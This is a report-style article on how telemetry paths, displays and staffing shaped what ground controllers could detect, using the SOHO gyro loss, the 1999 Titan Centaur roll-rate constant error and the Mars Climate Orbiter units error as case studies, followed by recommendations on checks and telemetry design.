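# How Telemetry and Displays Determine What Ground Controllers Can Detect in Automated Spacecraft

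## How controllers on the ground learn the state of a spacecraft

Ground controllers, who monitor and command a spacecraft from Earth, almost never see it after launch. They work from telemetry, the measurements and status reports that the spacecraft sends to the ground. Each quantity in the telemetry, such as a tank temperature or a switch position, is called a parameter. Controllers use parameters to infer whether a thruster has fired or a battery is charging, and the inference can fail even when most of the equipment works.

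Cameras are a partial exception. BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury by the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Japanese counterpart, left Earth in 2018 with three low-resolution cameras. According to ESA's *BepiColombo's beginning ends*, flight controllers used the pictures to check that solar arrays and antennas had unfolded correctly. But the pictures also came down by radio, and they showed only what was in the three cameras' view.

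### The path of one measurement

How fast a spacecraft is turning matters because a spinning spacecraft may point its antenna away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun.

A telemetry value starts as a sensor reading, commonly from a gyroscope. A gyroscope can fail or drift, and because the computer reads it only at intervals, it may miss a short disturbance between readings. A working sensor can also give a misleading reading. Space Daily's *During a close pass over comet 67P, Rosetta’s star trackers registered hundreds* (2026) describes how this happened to ESA's Rosetta probe in March 2015. Its star trackers, cameras that work out orientation from the pattern of stars, registered hundreds of sunlit dust grains as stars. Rosetta lost track of its orientation more than 400 million kilometres from Earth and shut down to a protective state. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard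 analysis method, gives an aviation example in which a wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero when the wheels lock, while the aircraft is still sliding down the runway.

The on-board computer reads the sensor, filters the signal and uses the result to steer, and any of these operations can alter the value. Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) describes an accident that began with such an error. In April 1999, a wrong constant in the software of a Titan rocket's upper stage changed its roll-rate data to zero. The stage lost control of its roll, then of its other axes, and left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

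Next, the computer packs values sampled at about the same time into a telemetry frame, a block with a fixed set of entries. ECSS, the European body for space engineering standards, defined a standard frame for sending data at a constant rate. The constant rate limits how much data can be sent, so any parameter the designers couldn't fit stays on board. A parameter included in only every tenth frame arrives a tenth as often as one included in every frame.

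The radio link delays data and can lose it altogether. A signal needs about eleven minutes to cross 200 million kilometres. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is now a light-day away, so controllers wait two days for the answer to a question. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Holding Their Breath as Radio Outage May Have Ended Voyager 1’s*, reports that the probe stopped sending science and engineering data on 14 November 2026. NASA's antennas still receive its carrier, the radio signal on which data is normally encoded, so controllers know little more than that the transmitter is running.

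Controllers can learn about a spacecraft from the frequency of its radio signal, which shifts when the spacecraft changes speed, much as an ambulance siren changes pitch when the ambulance passes. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) shows how controllers use this Doppler shift. On 3 September 2026, BepiColombo was due to drop the module that had carried it to Mercury. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026) reports that controllers expected the separation at 14:00, saw a Doppler shift consistent with it at 14:20, and received the confirming signal from the spacecraft at 15:49. For the hour and a half before that signal, they had good evidence that the module had separated but no report on the condition of the rest of the spacecraft.

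Recordings of the raw radio signal can yield a little more. In June 2026, NASA described how it lost MAVEN, a Mars orbiter. The spacecraft had passed behind Mars the previous December, and controllers detected no signal when it came out. The last telemetry before the passage showed every subsystem working normally, and the project manager told CBS News that there had been no sign of trouble in the week before either. Analysts later found a brief fragment of telemetry in the recordings, indicating that MAVEN had entered its protective state and was rotating unusually fast. A review board concluded from the rotation that the batteries had drained, but it had not established a root cause by June.

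The data travel from the station over ground circuits to a control centre, the last part of the network that ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2003) describes. Software there unpacks the frames, converts raw numbers into physical units and runs limit checks, which automatically flag any parameter that leaves a preset range. Errors on the ground can spoil good data from the spacecraft. Before NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, for example, a ground software file held thruster data in English units, but the trajectory models needed metric units.

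The value then appears on a controller's screen. Most satellite control rooms today show dense tables of telemetry and flat plots of values over time, often with separate displays and alarms for each subsystem, according to Buchner (2025) in *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training*. Practice varies between organisations. In the control centre of the International Space Station, each operator watches several screens, and more operators sit in back rooms. The displays can mix past, present and predicted values, and an operator who has to picture an orbit in three dimensions from flat plots has to do extra mental work. When displays are divided by subsystem, a fault that slightly disturbs power, temperature and orientation together may appear to three different people as three minor oddities.

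In the last step, an operator has to notice the number, compare it with its expected value, and decide whether the difference calls for action.

### Supervising a machine that mostly runs itself

Ground controllers supervise a distant spacecraft rather than steer it by hand. A person steering with readings eleven minutes old, and commands that took another eleven minutes to arrive, would keep correcting errors that no longer existed. Buchner notes that continuous control across a time delay makes a system unstable, and that this was an early reason for adopting supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening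 where necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring takes most of the supervisor's time.

In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer senses the effects of its own actions and adjusts them. In a looser sense, it only turns the operator's commands into detailed actions or condenses raw data for display. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the two arrangements may look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and so may not know whether it is correcting itself or carrying out instructions without checking the results. This is even harder to tell with flight software, which has no direct user interface. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024), a review of more than two dozen mishaps, notes that engineers can reach the software only through the radio link, which complicates diagnosis.

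The software's behaviour also depends on its mode, a setting that determines how it responds to a given input. The mode controllers most need to recognise is safe mode, a simple protective state in which the spacecraft stops all non-essential activity. A spacecraft enters safe mode by itself when it detects a serious anomaly, as Rosetta and MAVEN both did.

Controllers could not have known from the name of the mode alone whether BepiColombo had entered safe mode as planned or because of a fault. It apparently entered safe mode as part of the planned sequence after dropping its module in September 2026, but a fault caused it to do so again on 21 November. According to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode when its signal returned after a scheduled loss of contact. A software fault had cut short the engine burn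 that was to put it into orbit around Mercury. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the burn achieved roughly 77 percent of the planned change in velocity. The spacecraft still reached orbit, but with an orbital period of 75 hours instead of 58.

### Why a controller needs both a model and feedback

Feedback is information that a controller, human or machine, receives about the actual state of what it controls. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson draws on control theory for four conditions that any controller must meet. It must have a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process, and a way to determine the state of the process from feedback, which keeps the model up to date.

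The model can be as small as a thermostat's, which needs only the current and desired temperatures, or large enough to cover a whole airspace, as in air traffic control. According to Leveson, it always includes how the variables should relate to each other, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another. The model is part of the control software in a machine, and in a person it is a mental model of how the system behaves and what state it is in. People who supervise automation also need a model of the automation itself.

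Without feedback, controllers' model of a spacecraft becomes less accurate over time. Until contact resumed on 21 November, BepiColombo's controllers had a plan for a 58-hour orbit but could not know that the spacecraft had departed from it. Feedback is also hard to interpret without a model. A rotation rate of zero may come from a steady spacecraft, a failed gyroscope or a faulty filter, and only someone who knows what the spacecraft should be doing at that moment can begin to tell which. Because readings arrive after a delay, controllers must also use the model to estimate the spacecraft's current state.

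The same requirement applies to machines. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, had sensors that detected when its legs touched the ground, but they typically gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers understood this behaviour, but the software requirements did not describe it. In the most likely account of the loss, the software recorded the false signal as a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. In this account, false feedback gave the software a false model of the lander's state, which led it to issue a command that would have been correct on the ground. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a lander of this kind to teach the control loop.

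According to the *STPA Handbook*, a controller's model can go wrong because the necessary feedback doesn't exist, arrives late or never, or is incorrect, or because the controller misinterprets or ignores it. The handbook also warns that controllers may assume an earlier command worked, which is especially dangerous when there is no feedback to show whether it did.

### Leveson's claim, and how far her evidence goes

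Leveson wrote in a 2004 study that ground controllers "rely on indirect information about the object they are controlling" and that their effectiveness depends on what information they get and on its format.

Ground controllers learn the state of a spacecraft through telemetry and displays, but the evidence in Leveson's study that poor displays cause them to miss faults is suggestive at best. Leveson examined five losses from 1996 to 1999. Operators played a part in three of them, and all three accident reports raised human factors. Because the study covers only accidents, it can't show how often controllers with equally poor displays caught a fault in time. It also doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the person reading it. Leveson found that operations staff on two of the three missions didn't understand the system or the software well enough to interpret the data, which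 points to training at least as much as to displays. Leveson accepts either better-designed automation or new training methods as a remedy.

The psychologist Donald Norman had already blamed poor feedback for many troubles with automation. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy had written that a supervisor should ideally receive all the information appropriate to a decision but no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts to conditions that may need attention and some help in weighing the possible responses. The limit on information matters to designers because a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system, and an extra parameter on the screen can make the others harder to find. Researchers can test the part about format by giving two groups the same data in different layouts and counting the faults each group detects.

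### Four ways a fault can stay hidden

A fault may be *unmeasured*, either because no sensor covers the quantity that would reveal it or because the sensor responds to something else, as Rosetta's star trackers did to dust. Only a change to the spacecraft or its software can fix this, so designers usually have to foresee the need before launch. Controllers can sometimes work around the gap with indirect evidence. During a thruster test in September 2026, BepiColombo's team watched power, temperature, pressure, acceleration and the Doppler shift together so that their judgement did not depend on any single sensor.

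Data that would reveal a fault may be measured but *unsent*. The telemetry frame may have no place for the value, the value may still be in memory, or the link may be down. Better displays cannot help controllers in any of these cases. MAVEN's last normal telemetry showed no sign of a fault, and afterwards the ground team could only send restart commands without telemetry to show their effect.

Data about a fault may be sent but *unusable*, because the ground system does not display them or displays them in a form that people cannot use. SOHO, a solar observatory that controllers lost contact with in 1998, stored the last three telemetry frames before each entry into safe mode, but its operators had no usable way to display them. Data are also unusable when the people who need them do not know about them. The navigation team of Mars Climate Orbiter did not know that the spacecraft was sending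 down tracking data that could have exposed the error in the ground software.

Finally, the data may show a fault that people misunderstand. Before the 1999 Titan launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed that the roll-rate data looked wrong. He could not identify the problem, partly because he had no documented procedure for reviewing the data and no reference value to compare them with.

This division has no separate category for incorrect data, although the *STPA Handbook* includes one. When software corrupts a value on board, the true value is never sent. Someone who knows what to expect may still detect the fault from the false value, as nearly happened on the Titan launch pad. A roll rate of zero looked plausible because the rocket was standing still, but a working system would have registered the Earth's rotation.

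## Three missions in which controllers had warning data and missed the fault

On the night of 24 June 1998, one of SOHO's gyroscopes read zero while another showed the spacecraft turning. Controllers switched off the second, which was reading correctly, and relied on the first, which had stopped. They lost contact with the spacecraft within an hour. A joint investigation board found no anomaly on board and traced the loss to errors on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

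### What each of SOHO's gyroscopes did

ESA supplied SOHO, NASA launched it in December 1995, and a contractor's flight operations team ran it from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. It orbits a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun and keeps one axis pointed at the Sun. Roll is rotation about this axis. A Sun sensor shows whether the axis has moved off the Sun, but it reveals little about roll, because the Sun stays in the centre of its view however fast the spacecraft rolls.

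SOHO therefore carried three gyroscopes to measure roll, each serving different equipment. Gyro A supplied the roll rate in safe mode, when hard-wired electronics fired thrusters to keep the spacecraft facing the Sun without the attitude computer. Gyro B supplied a detector that put SOHO into safe mode if it rolled too fast. Gyro C supplied the attitude computer whenever the computer steered with thrusters. Gyro A also replaced gyro C for the first stage of recovery from safe mode, so both safe mode and recovery depended on gyro A.

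This kind of gyro shows a slight rotation even when the spacecraft is still. Controllers measured this drift from time to time and sent the value to the attitude computer, which subtracted it from the gyro's reading.

Gyros wear out, and SOHO needed its gyros only during thruster operations and in safe mode. Late in 1996, another European satellite had gyro trouble, and the two agencies were discussing a longer mission for SOHO. The operations team decided to stop the gyros whenever the spacecraft didn't need them.

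### Two errors in the stored commands

Controllers operated SOHO largely through stored command sequences. In February 1997 the operations team changed a sequence called A_CONFIG_N, which until then had only reconfigured the gyros after a calibration, and gave it an option to stop gyro A. Any sequence that stops gyro A must also enable the on-board software that restarts it when the spacecraft enters safe mode. An older sequence, IRU-REST, did both correctly. An engineer from SOHO's manufacturer, Matra Marconi Space, had explained this requirement to the team by email, but the person who changed A_CONFIG_N left out the command to enable the software.

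Nobody outside the operations team learned of the change. The sequence kept its old name, so a reviewer who read only the names in a day's script could not have known that it now stopped a gyro. The option went unused for sixteen months. According to the NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue*, ground crews had recovered from four earlier entries into safe mode because the option was not in use.

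On 24 June 1998 the team calibrated the gyros and then adjusted the speed of SOHO's reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the spacecraft by speeding up or slowing down. The team had planned the two jobs for separate days but combined them because of a scheduling problem with NASA's antennas. Because one job directly followed the other, the team had no reason to stop any gyro. The revised script used the new option anyway, and gyro A stopped without its automatic restart.

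A different sequence left gyro B in its high-gain setting, so it indicated 20 times the true roll rate. In *SOHO's Recovery*, Vandenbussche attributes this to a change the team had made to the procedure in May. The table lists the night's main events from the NASA/ESA timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:08, 24 June | Controllers arm the roll-rate detector with gyro B still in high gain |
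| 23:16 | The detector triggers safe mode, and telemetry drops out |
| 23:20 | The team moves from a new control room to the old one |
| 23:55 | Telemetry resumes at a low rate |
| 01:25, 25 June | The team begins recovery |
| 02:34:26 | Thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft |
| 02:35:10 | The detector triggers safe mode again |
| 03:21 | The team begins a second recovery |
| 03:53 | The team switches gyro B off and leaves the detector disabled |
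| 04:35 | Thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft again |
| 04:38:46 | An error in Sun pointing triggers safe mode a third time |
| 04:43:56 | Telemetry stops |

The first entry into safe mode was a false alarm, because SOHO had not been rolling abnormally. Controllers found and corrected the gain error in gyro B but did not notice that gyro A had stopped.

During the recovery, controllers sent the attitude computer a drift value for gyro A of about 0.58 degrees per hour. The computer took control at 02:20 and subtracted this drift from a reading of zero, so it calculated a slow rotation that was not happening. Over a quarter of an hour the calculated rotation added up to about 0.15 degrees, and the computer fired thrusters to cancel it. Gyro A kept reading zero, so the computer could not detect the thrusters' effect and kept firing. Within 44 seconds SOHO was rolling fast enough to trip gyro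 B's detector, this time correctly.

After the team switched gyro B off, the same process began again at 04:35 with no detector to interrupt it. The spacecraft rolled faster for almost four minutes, until its wobble had moved its axis more than five degrees off the Sun. Vandenbussche puts the roll rate by then at about 7 degrees per second, far more than the safe-mode electronics were designed to control. The third entry into safe mode could not stop the spacecraft from tumbling, and telemetry ended five minutes later.

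According to Vandenbussche, ground stations picked up SOHO's carrier signal on 3 August, 39 days after contact was lost, and telemetry on 8 August, after 44 days. The spacecraft returned to normal operation on 25 September, and checks of its scientific instruments ended on 5 November. These ESA dates do not support Leveson's statement that controllers restored communication after four months, since only the instrument checks ended that late. Two of the three gyros no longer worked. In early December NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) warned that the loss of spare roll gyros made any future recovery riskier, and the last gyro failed on 21 December. Engineers then rewrote the control software so that SOHO could fly without gyros.

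### Why the team blamed the working gyro

After the second entry into safe mode, gyro A read zero and gyro B showed a varying roll rate. The operations manager and the manufacturer's engineer quickly concluded that gyro B had failed. As Vandenbussche notes, operators expected a zero reading in safe mode, which is supposed to hold the roll still, so gyro A looked normal. Gyro B had also caused the false alarm a little over three hours earlier. That may have made it easier to suspect, although the board does not mention this possibility.

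The team could not tell from the two readings alone which explanation was right. A stopped gyro always reads zero, and a working gyro also reads zero, apart from a small drift, when the spacecraft is not rolling. To find out, the team had to look at how the readings changed when the thrusters fired, and at other parameters. The predictions below follow from how the gyros and thrusters worked, and the last column gives the NASA/ESA findings.

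| Evidence | If gyro A has stopped and SOHO is rolling | If gyro B is faulty and SOHO is steady | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyro A | Zero, even while roll thrusters fire | Close to zero, with a small change at each firing | Zero throughout |
| Gyro B | A rate that changes as the thrusters change the roll | A rate unrelated to the thrusters | A varying rate other than zero |
| Thruster firings | Prolonged or repeated, because gyro A never registers their effect | Brief, because gyro A registers their effect | Activity that did not fit gyro A's constant zero |
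| Sun sensor | Sun near the centre at first, then moving as the spacecraft begins to wobble | Sun near the centre | Variations that did not fit gyro A's constant zero |

The evidence favours a stopped gyro A, though some of it is weaker than it may appear in the table. The board gives no values for the thruster firings or the Sun-sensor variations, so it is hard to judge how noticeable they were. The Sun sensor was a poor guide to roll, and SOHO was still pointing at the Sun within its normal limits after the second entry. An erratic fault could also have caused the varying rate from gyro B.

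The best clue was gyro A's reading just before the second entry. Roll thrusters had been spinning the spacecraft for 44 seconds, so the reading should have changed if gyro A was working. Comparing the thruster record with gyro A's readings would have tested gyro A without relying on gyro B.

SOHO's procedures called for a formal review by senior managers and engineers before anyone could declare a key component failed, but nobody convened one. Switching off gyro B also removed the protection against excessive roll, the only automatic function that had correctly responded to the real fault.

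### The stored frames that nobody displayed

In safe mode, SOHO automatically switched to a more limited telemetry format, which left controllers with less data. According to the NASA/ESA board, the three telemetry frames the spacecraft stored on board before it entered safe mode would have made it obvious that gyro A was not spinning.

The old control room could not display the frames conveniently. Somebody had reported this problem in 1994, more than a year before launch, but it was still unresolved in 1998. A new control room, still being tested, could display them conveniently. The team was working there when SOHO first entered safe mode, but nobody displayed the frames, which the board found ironic.

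Judging by the board's timeline, this was less of a missed opportunity than it sounds. Telemetry dropped out at the moment of the entry, the team left for the old room four minutes later, and telemetry did not resume for another 35 minutes. The computer kept the frames on board, so they probably had not reached the ground before the dropout. If they had not, the team could have seen them in the new room only by staying or going back. The decision to leave is also understandable, because a software change connected with the new room had already sent a reaction wheel to the wrong speed that evening.

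Leveson gives a simpler version, in which operators were "unable to display this information in a usable format" and could have avoided the loss if they had had it. She leaves out the new control room and describes an inconvenient display as unusable. The difference matters because an operator with enough time and reason may still work through an inconvenient display. Controllers could also have found the state of the spacecraft without the stored frames, by viewing a recording of the telemetry from before the entry.

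### How much of the loss a better display explains

The operations script required staff to confirm that gyro A was spinning and to evaluate the three stored frames before starting a recovery, but they did neither. The board concluded that checking gyro A at any time during the emergency, which lasted more than five hours, would have prevented the loss. On this evidence, the main failure was that staff skipped a required check.

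Haste is one likely reason. SOHO's designers intended safe mode to protect the spacecraft for at least 48 hours while people worked out what was wrong. The team began its first recovery after about two hours and its second after 46 minutes. In March 1998 it had taken a similar shortcut after one safe-mode entry and caused another, but recovered the spacecraft without lasting damage. The board thought this experience had given the team false confidence.

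The team was also overloaded. It had a plan of difficult operations running until 29 June, with no extra staff and no time set aside for problems. When SOHO entered safe mode the second time, the manufacturer's engineer was trying to explain why NASA's and ESA's simulators gave different results for a coming manoeuvre, while also dealing with a scientist's request to service an instrument. The operations team relied heavily on this engineer and one ESA manager for knowledge of the spacecraft, but neither knew the language the team used to write command sequences. NASA's operations director spent less than a tenth of his time on SOHO and had taken over the post three weeks earlier.

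The board lists thirteen indirect factors, including the unresolved display report. Several others concern changes to procedures that nobody outside the team had reviewed or that the team had not tested together. These factors explain how gyro A came to be stopped, but not why controllers failed to notice it. The display, the haste and the staffing are competing explanations for that failure.

These explanations can all be true, because an awkward display makes a check take more work, and people in a hurry are likely to skip such checks. Nobody knows whether the same tired team would have looked at the frames if they had appeared on the screen automatically, so it is impossible to tell from the accident how much each factor contributed. The board also had the benefit of hindsight when it judged that the frames would have made the fault obvious. Controllers were already looking at one symptom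 of the stopped gyro, its unchanging zero, and they took it for a sign of health.

Another missed fault suggests that monitoring was weak even when nobody was rushing. Between January 1997 and May 1998, three of the four regulators that let SOHO draw on its batteries switched off without a command, and no one noticed. According to Vandenbussche, only one battery was connected when SOHO began to tumble, with a limit of 14.5 amperes instead of the 50 that two batteries could supply. The NASA/ESA board found no evidence that this had contributed to the loss of control, but thought it might have shortened the final minutes of telemetry. The board recommended limit checks on every critical parameter and, if possible, on all telemetry.

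Leveson's more useful argument is that a hazard analysis would have identified the roll rate and the status of gyros A and B as critical, and engineers could then have planned how to show operators the gyros' current state. A plain indication that gyro A was not spinning would have been easier for a hurried team to interpret than three stored frames. One of the board's consultants, Christine Mitchell of Georgia Tech, was known for experiments on control-room displays, yet Leveson points out that the board's report leaves many questions about the operators' information unanswered.

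### A rocket that should have registered the Earth's rotation

The Titan launch of April 1999 shows how a steady zero reading can pass as normal even when it is physically wrong. The Earth turns at 15.04 degrees per hour, and a rocket standing upright at Cape Canaveral, at a latitude of about 28.5 degrees, turns with it. The rocket's rotation about its long axis is 15.04 × sin 28.5°, or about 7.2 degrees per hour. The gyros in the Centaur, the rocket's upper stage, measured this rotation, but a wrong constant in the software reduced the reading to zero or nearly zero.

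The constant belonged to a filter between the gyros and the flight control software. Engineers had added the filter to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite, and kept it for consistency after finding that the satellite did not need it. According to Leveson, citing the accident report, an engineer typed the constant by hand because the original electronic file had disappeared, and entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Another engineer compared the printed values with the design, but the two lists used different number formats and he missed the mistake. Later tests used default or simulated constants, so they could not reveal it.

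The wrong constant affected readings at the launch site, where staff noticed a week before launch that roll values were much lower than they had expected. A guidance engineer left a voice message for the designers in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. When the lead designer and the supervisor eventually spoke, they agreed that the values had changed because of a new flight tape, the file of software and constants loaded into the rocket. They were right, but the tape contained the wrong constant, and they had not checked whether the new values were correct. The Denver engineers did not ask for a printout of the readings or speak to the engineer who had raised the concern.

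On launch day, another engineer saw the low roll rates and checked whether the gyros were sensing the Earth's rotation. The check passed, correctly showing that the gyros worked, but its software used default filter constants instead of those on the flight tape, so it did not test the faulty part of the system. The ground crew apparently did not know this. Passing such a check can do harm because it gives people a reason to dismiss a reading they were right to worry about.

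The engineer had no reference value, and a note beside the reading saying that it should be about 7.2 degrees per hour might have been enough to reveal the fault. A graph of the accumulated rotation might also have revealed it, because the line should have risen by about 7 degrees every hour but would have stayed almost flat. Leveson reports that the accident board thought monitoring or plotting the rates in this way could have identified the problem.

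Someone would still have had to read the reference value. After staff cuts, managers had not said who should monitor which data, and nobody was responsible for checking the roll rate or the constants once the tape was in the rocket. Only the engineers who had designed the constants understood what the filter did. Still, the case for a better display is in one respect stronger here than for SOHO, because a reference would have reached several people at the Titan launch site who had seen the suspicious values and were already trying to find out what they meant.

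### Data the navigators did not know about

Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had signs of an error for about five months before they lost the spacecraft on 23 September 1999. The orbiter periodically fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels. Each firing slightly changed its path, and the navigators had to include these changes in their estimates. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's single solar panel, so the firings were 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected.

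The mix-up of English and metric units made the navigation software underestimate the effect of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes why the navigators had difficulty tracing the error. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the thruster files unusable, so the navigators estimated the effects from emails listing the firing times. They began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that something was wrong with the data.

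The radio signal was little help because its Doppler shift shows only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. An error too small to stand out in the tracking data could therefore accumulate in the direction that mattered most.

The navigators did not learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending down its own calculation of the velocity change from each firing, in the correct units. They had assumed that the orbiter closely resembled an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor, and had not taken part in the new orbiter's design reviews or in tests of the ground software. NASA's board thought that comparing the spacecraft's values with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

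Comparing the spacecraft's values directly with the ground file looks even more promising, because they should have differed by the same factor of 4.45 at every firing. The spacecraft and the ground software both calculated their values from the thrusters' rated performance and firing times. The comparison therefore could not have revealed an error in the rated performance, but it could have revealed an error in the ground software's units. A second source of data can be useful without being fully independent, provided it does not share the suspected fault.

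As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators estimated its path from Doppler data alone, from distance measurements alone, and from both together. The estimates from Doppler data alone consistently put the path closer to the planet than the others did, and the team did not resolve the disagreement. After the last planned course correction, on 15 September, the lowest point was supposed to be 226 kilometres above Mars, but new estimates in the following week put it at 150 to 170. An hour before arrival, the estimate was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 kilometres, and a later calculation with corrected thrust data put the lowest point at 57.

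Every revision lowered the estimated path, making the approach more dangerous. The operations team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one, and the commands for entering orbit left no time for it. During the approach, one navigator and a team leader handled navigation while their organisation ran three missions. They had reported earlier discrepancies informally and by email, outside the problem-tracking system, so nobody was obliged to resolve them.

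The navigators knew that their estimates conflicted, but they lacked the most useful data because they did not know to ask for it. Display design therefore explains little of this loss. A catalogue of every parameter relevant to the spacecraft's path, and training on how the spacecraft produces each one, would have addressed the problem more directly than a clearer display.

### Checks before acting on conflicting readings

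When two readings disagree, operators should first check whether each sensor is switched on, running and set correctly, because they cannot determine this from the readings alone. On SOHO, this check would have revealed gyro B's wrong gain and, later that day, gyro A's stopped wheel. Recovery procedures should start with this check and require operators to record the result before sending the next command.

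Operators can then write down what each explanation predicts for parameters other than the two in dispute. They should look for a prediction on which the explanations differ, since more evidence that fits both will only make them more confident in the one they already favour. Past data may already contain such a test. On SOHO, for example, the 44 seconds of thruster firing had shown how gyro A responded to real motion.

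If the records are inconclusive, operators can run a test using a small deliberate action or a known physical effect. A working roll gyro should respond to a short thruster pulse, and on the launch pad it should register the Earth's rotation. The test has to include the sensor, software and constants that the spacecraft will use in flight, or it may pass despite a fault, as the Titan check did. Automatic protection should stay on during the test.

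Controllers should also consider the consequences of being wrong when they choose which sensor to keep. If gyro B had been faulty, leaving it on might have caused another unnecessary entry into safe mode and lost some observing time. Because it was working, switching it off removed SOHO's protection from excessive roll. The team could have left gyro B on without deciding whether its readings were correct. Disabling a sensor used for protection should therefore require stronger evidence than leaving it on, as well as approval from someone who is not trying to keep the day's schedule.

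Waiting is often the easiest way to get that evidence if the spacecraft is stable. SOHO's safe mode was less reliable than the team believed because it depended on the stopped gyro, but the spacecraft stayed pointed at the Sun for more than an hour and a half after entering safe mode the second time. It began to spin up again only after the team had returned control to the attitude computer. Teams cannot always wait, as during Mars Climate Orbiter's approach to Mars. In such cases, they need to decide in advance which disagreement between estimates will trigger a protective manoeuvre, and have the commands ready.

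An unresolved disagreement should be assigned to a named person with a deadline for answering it. That person should speak to whoever first noticed the anomaly and look at the original readings. An explanation such as "the software changed" should not close the question until someone has calculated what the new reading should be.

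## Choosing what a spacecraft reports, how often, and what it stores

Before launch, engineers decide most of what controllers will be able to learn about a spacecraft. They choose which quantities will have sensors, which readings go into the telemetry frame and how often, and which stay in memory until controllers request them. Leveson cites an estimate that project teams make 70 to 90 percent of their safety-related decisions during early concept development. After launch, controllers can sometimes change the contents of a frame by sending new software, but they cannot add a sensor.

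### Starting from the states that could end a mission

Leveson prefers to start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the states that could lead to a loss, and to use the results to design the feedback channels. She made this argument about SOHO's roll rate and gyros. A list of available sensors is a poor starting point because it includes readings that nobody will act on and omits quantities that nobody thought to measure.

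A team can apply this idea to one hazardous state at a time. It writes down what each parameter would read in that state and in normal operation, and keeps the parameters whose readings would differ. The time between the start of the hazard and serious damage sets the sampling rate. Priority depends on how urgently someone needs the reading to make a decision, and whatever an investigator would need afterwards goes into storage. Here are four examples:

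| Hazardous state | Readings that differ from normal operation | What follows for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft rolls while its roll gyro is stopped | Gyro wheel running or stopped, thruster firing times | Send both in every frame and store the minutes before any entry into safe mode |
| The batteries drain because the solar panels face away from the Sun | Battery voltage and current, direction of the Sun, rotation rate | Send these first at low data rates, because power may last only hours |
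| An ion engine stops during weeks of planned thrust | Engine state, acceleration | A report every few days is enough |
| A lander's software registers a landing in mid-air | Each leg sensor, estimated altitude, engine commands | Transmit live, because there may be no later chance |

A parameter that reads the same whether or not a hazard is present is useless for detecting that hazard, however important the parameter seems. The output of SOHO's gyro A is an example.

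The method works only if the team describes each hazard specifically. Leveson criticises the hazard list that JPL, the NASA laboratory in charge of Mars Polar Lander, drew up after the spacecraft was lost. The list named specific hardware events, such as the descent engines shutting down too early, but had only one software entry for every phase of the landing, "Flight software fails to execute properly". That entry is too vague to help engineers choose a sensor. Leveson's replacement, software that shuts down the descent engines prematurely, lets them identify the touchdown signals and the altitude as relevant. A risk analysis based only on past problems is also too narrow. The Titan programme's analysis considered only problems from previous launches, and therefore rated the preparation of software constants as low risk.

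Even a careful team will miss some hazards. Leveson knew how the SOHO accident had happened when she wrote that an analysis "surely" would have identified the spacecraft's critical parameters. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* cites a study by Prokop of software failures in 31 spaceflight systems and 24 systems from other industries. In 40 percent of the cases, the software lacked code for the situation that arose, often because nobody had written a requirement for it. A team that did not foresee a situation is unlikely to have chosen telemetry for it. Some capacity should therefore go to general diagnosis, such as an occasional snapshot of every parameter and a command that reads out any part of the computer's memory.

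### Fitting the list into a slow link

A spacecraft that samples 2,000 parameters of 16 bits each once a second produces 2,000 × 16 = 32,000 bits per second. If it can no longer point its main antenna at Earth, it may have to use a small one with a far lower data rate. At 40 bit/s, sending one set of samples would take 32,000 ÷ 40 = 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, even without the extra bits for addressing and error correction. SOHO sent telemetry for only about five minutes after its third entry into safe mode. At 40 bit/s, controllers would have received less than half of one set in that time.

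At 40 bit/s, a separate emergency frame lets designers send critical values much more often. A switch position needs one bit instead of 16, so 64 switch positions fit into 64 bits. Another 24 critical measurements at full precision take 384 bits, and the time and frame number take 32. Adding 20 places that the remaining 1,912 parameters take turns using brings the frame to 800 bits. Controllers then receive the critical values every 20 seconds instead of every 800, but they wait 96 frames, or 32 minutes, for a full round of the remaining parameters.

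In an emergency, the spacecraft should first send its mode, battery state, rotation rate and orientation to the Sun, which controllers need to judge how long it can survive. It should then send the status of the equipment that safe mode depends on, which on SOHO meant gyro A, followed by the reason it entered safe mode and the readings from just before. It can send scientific data and the histories of healthy equipment later.

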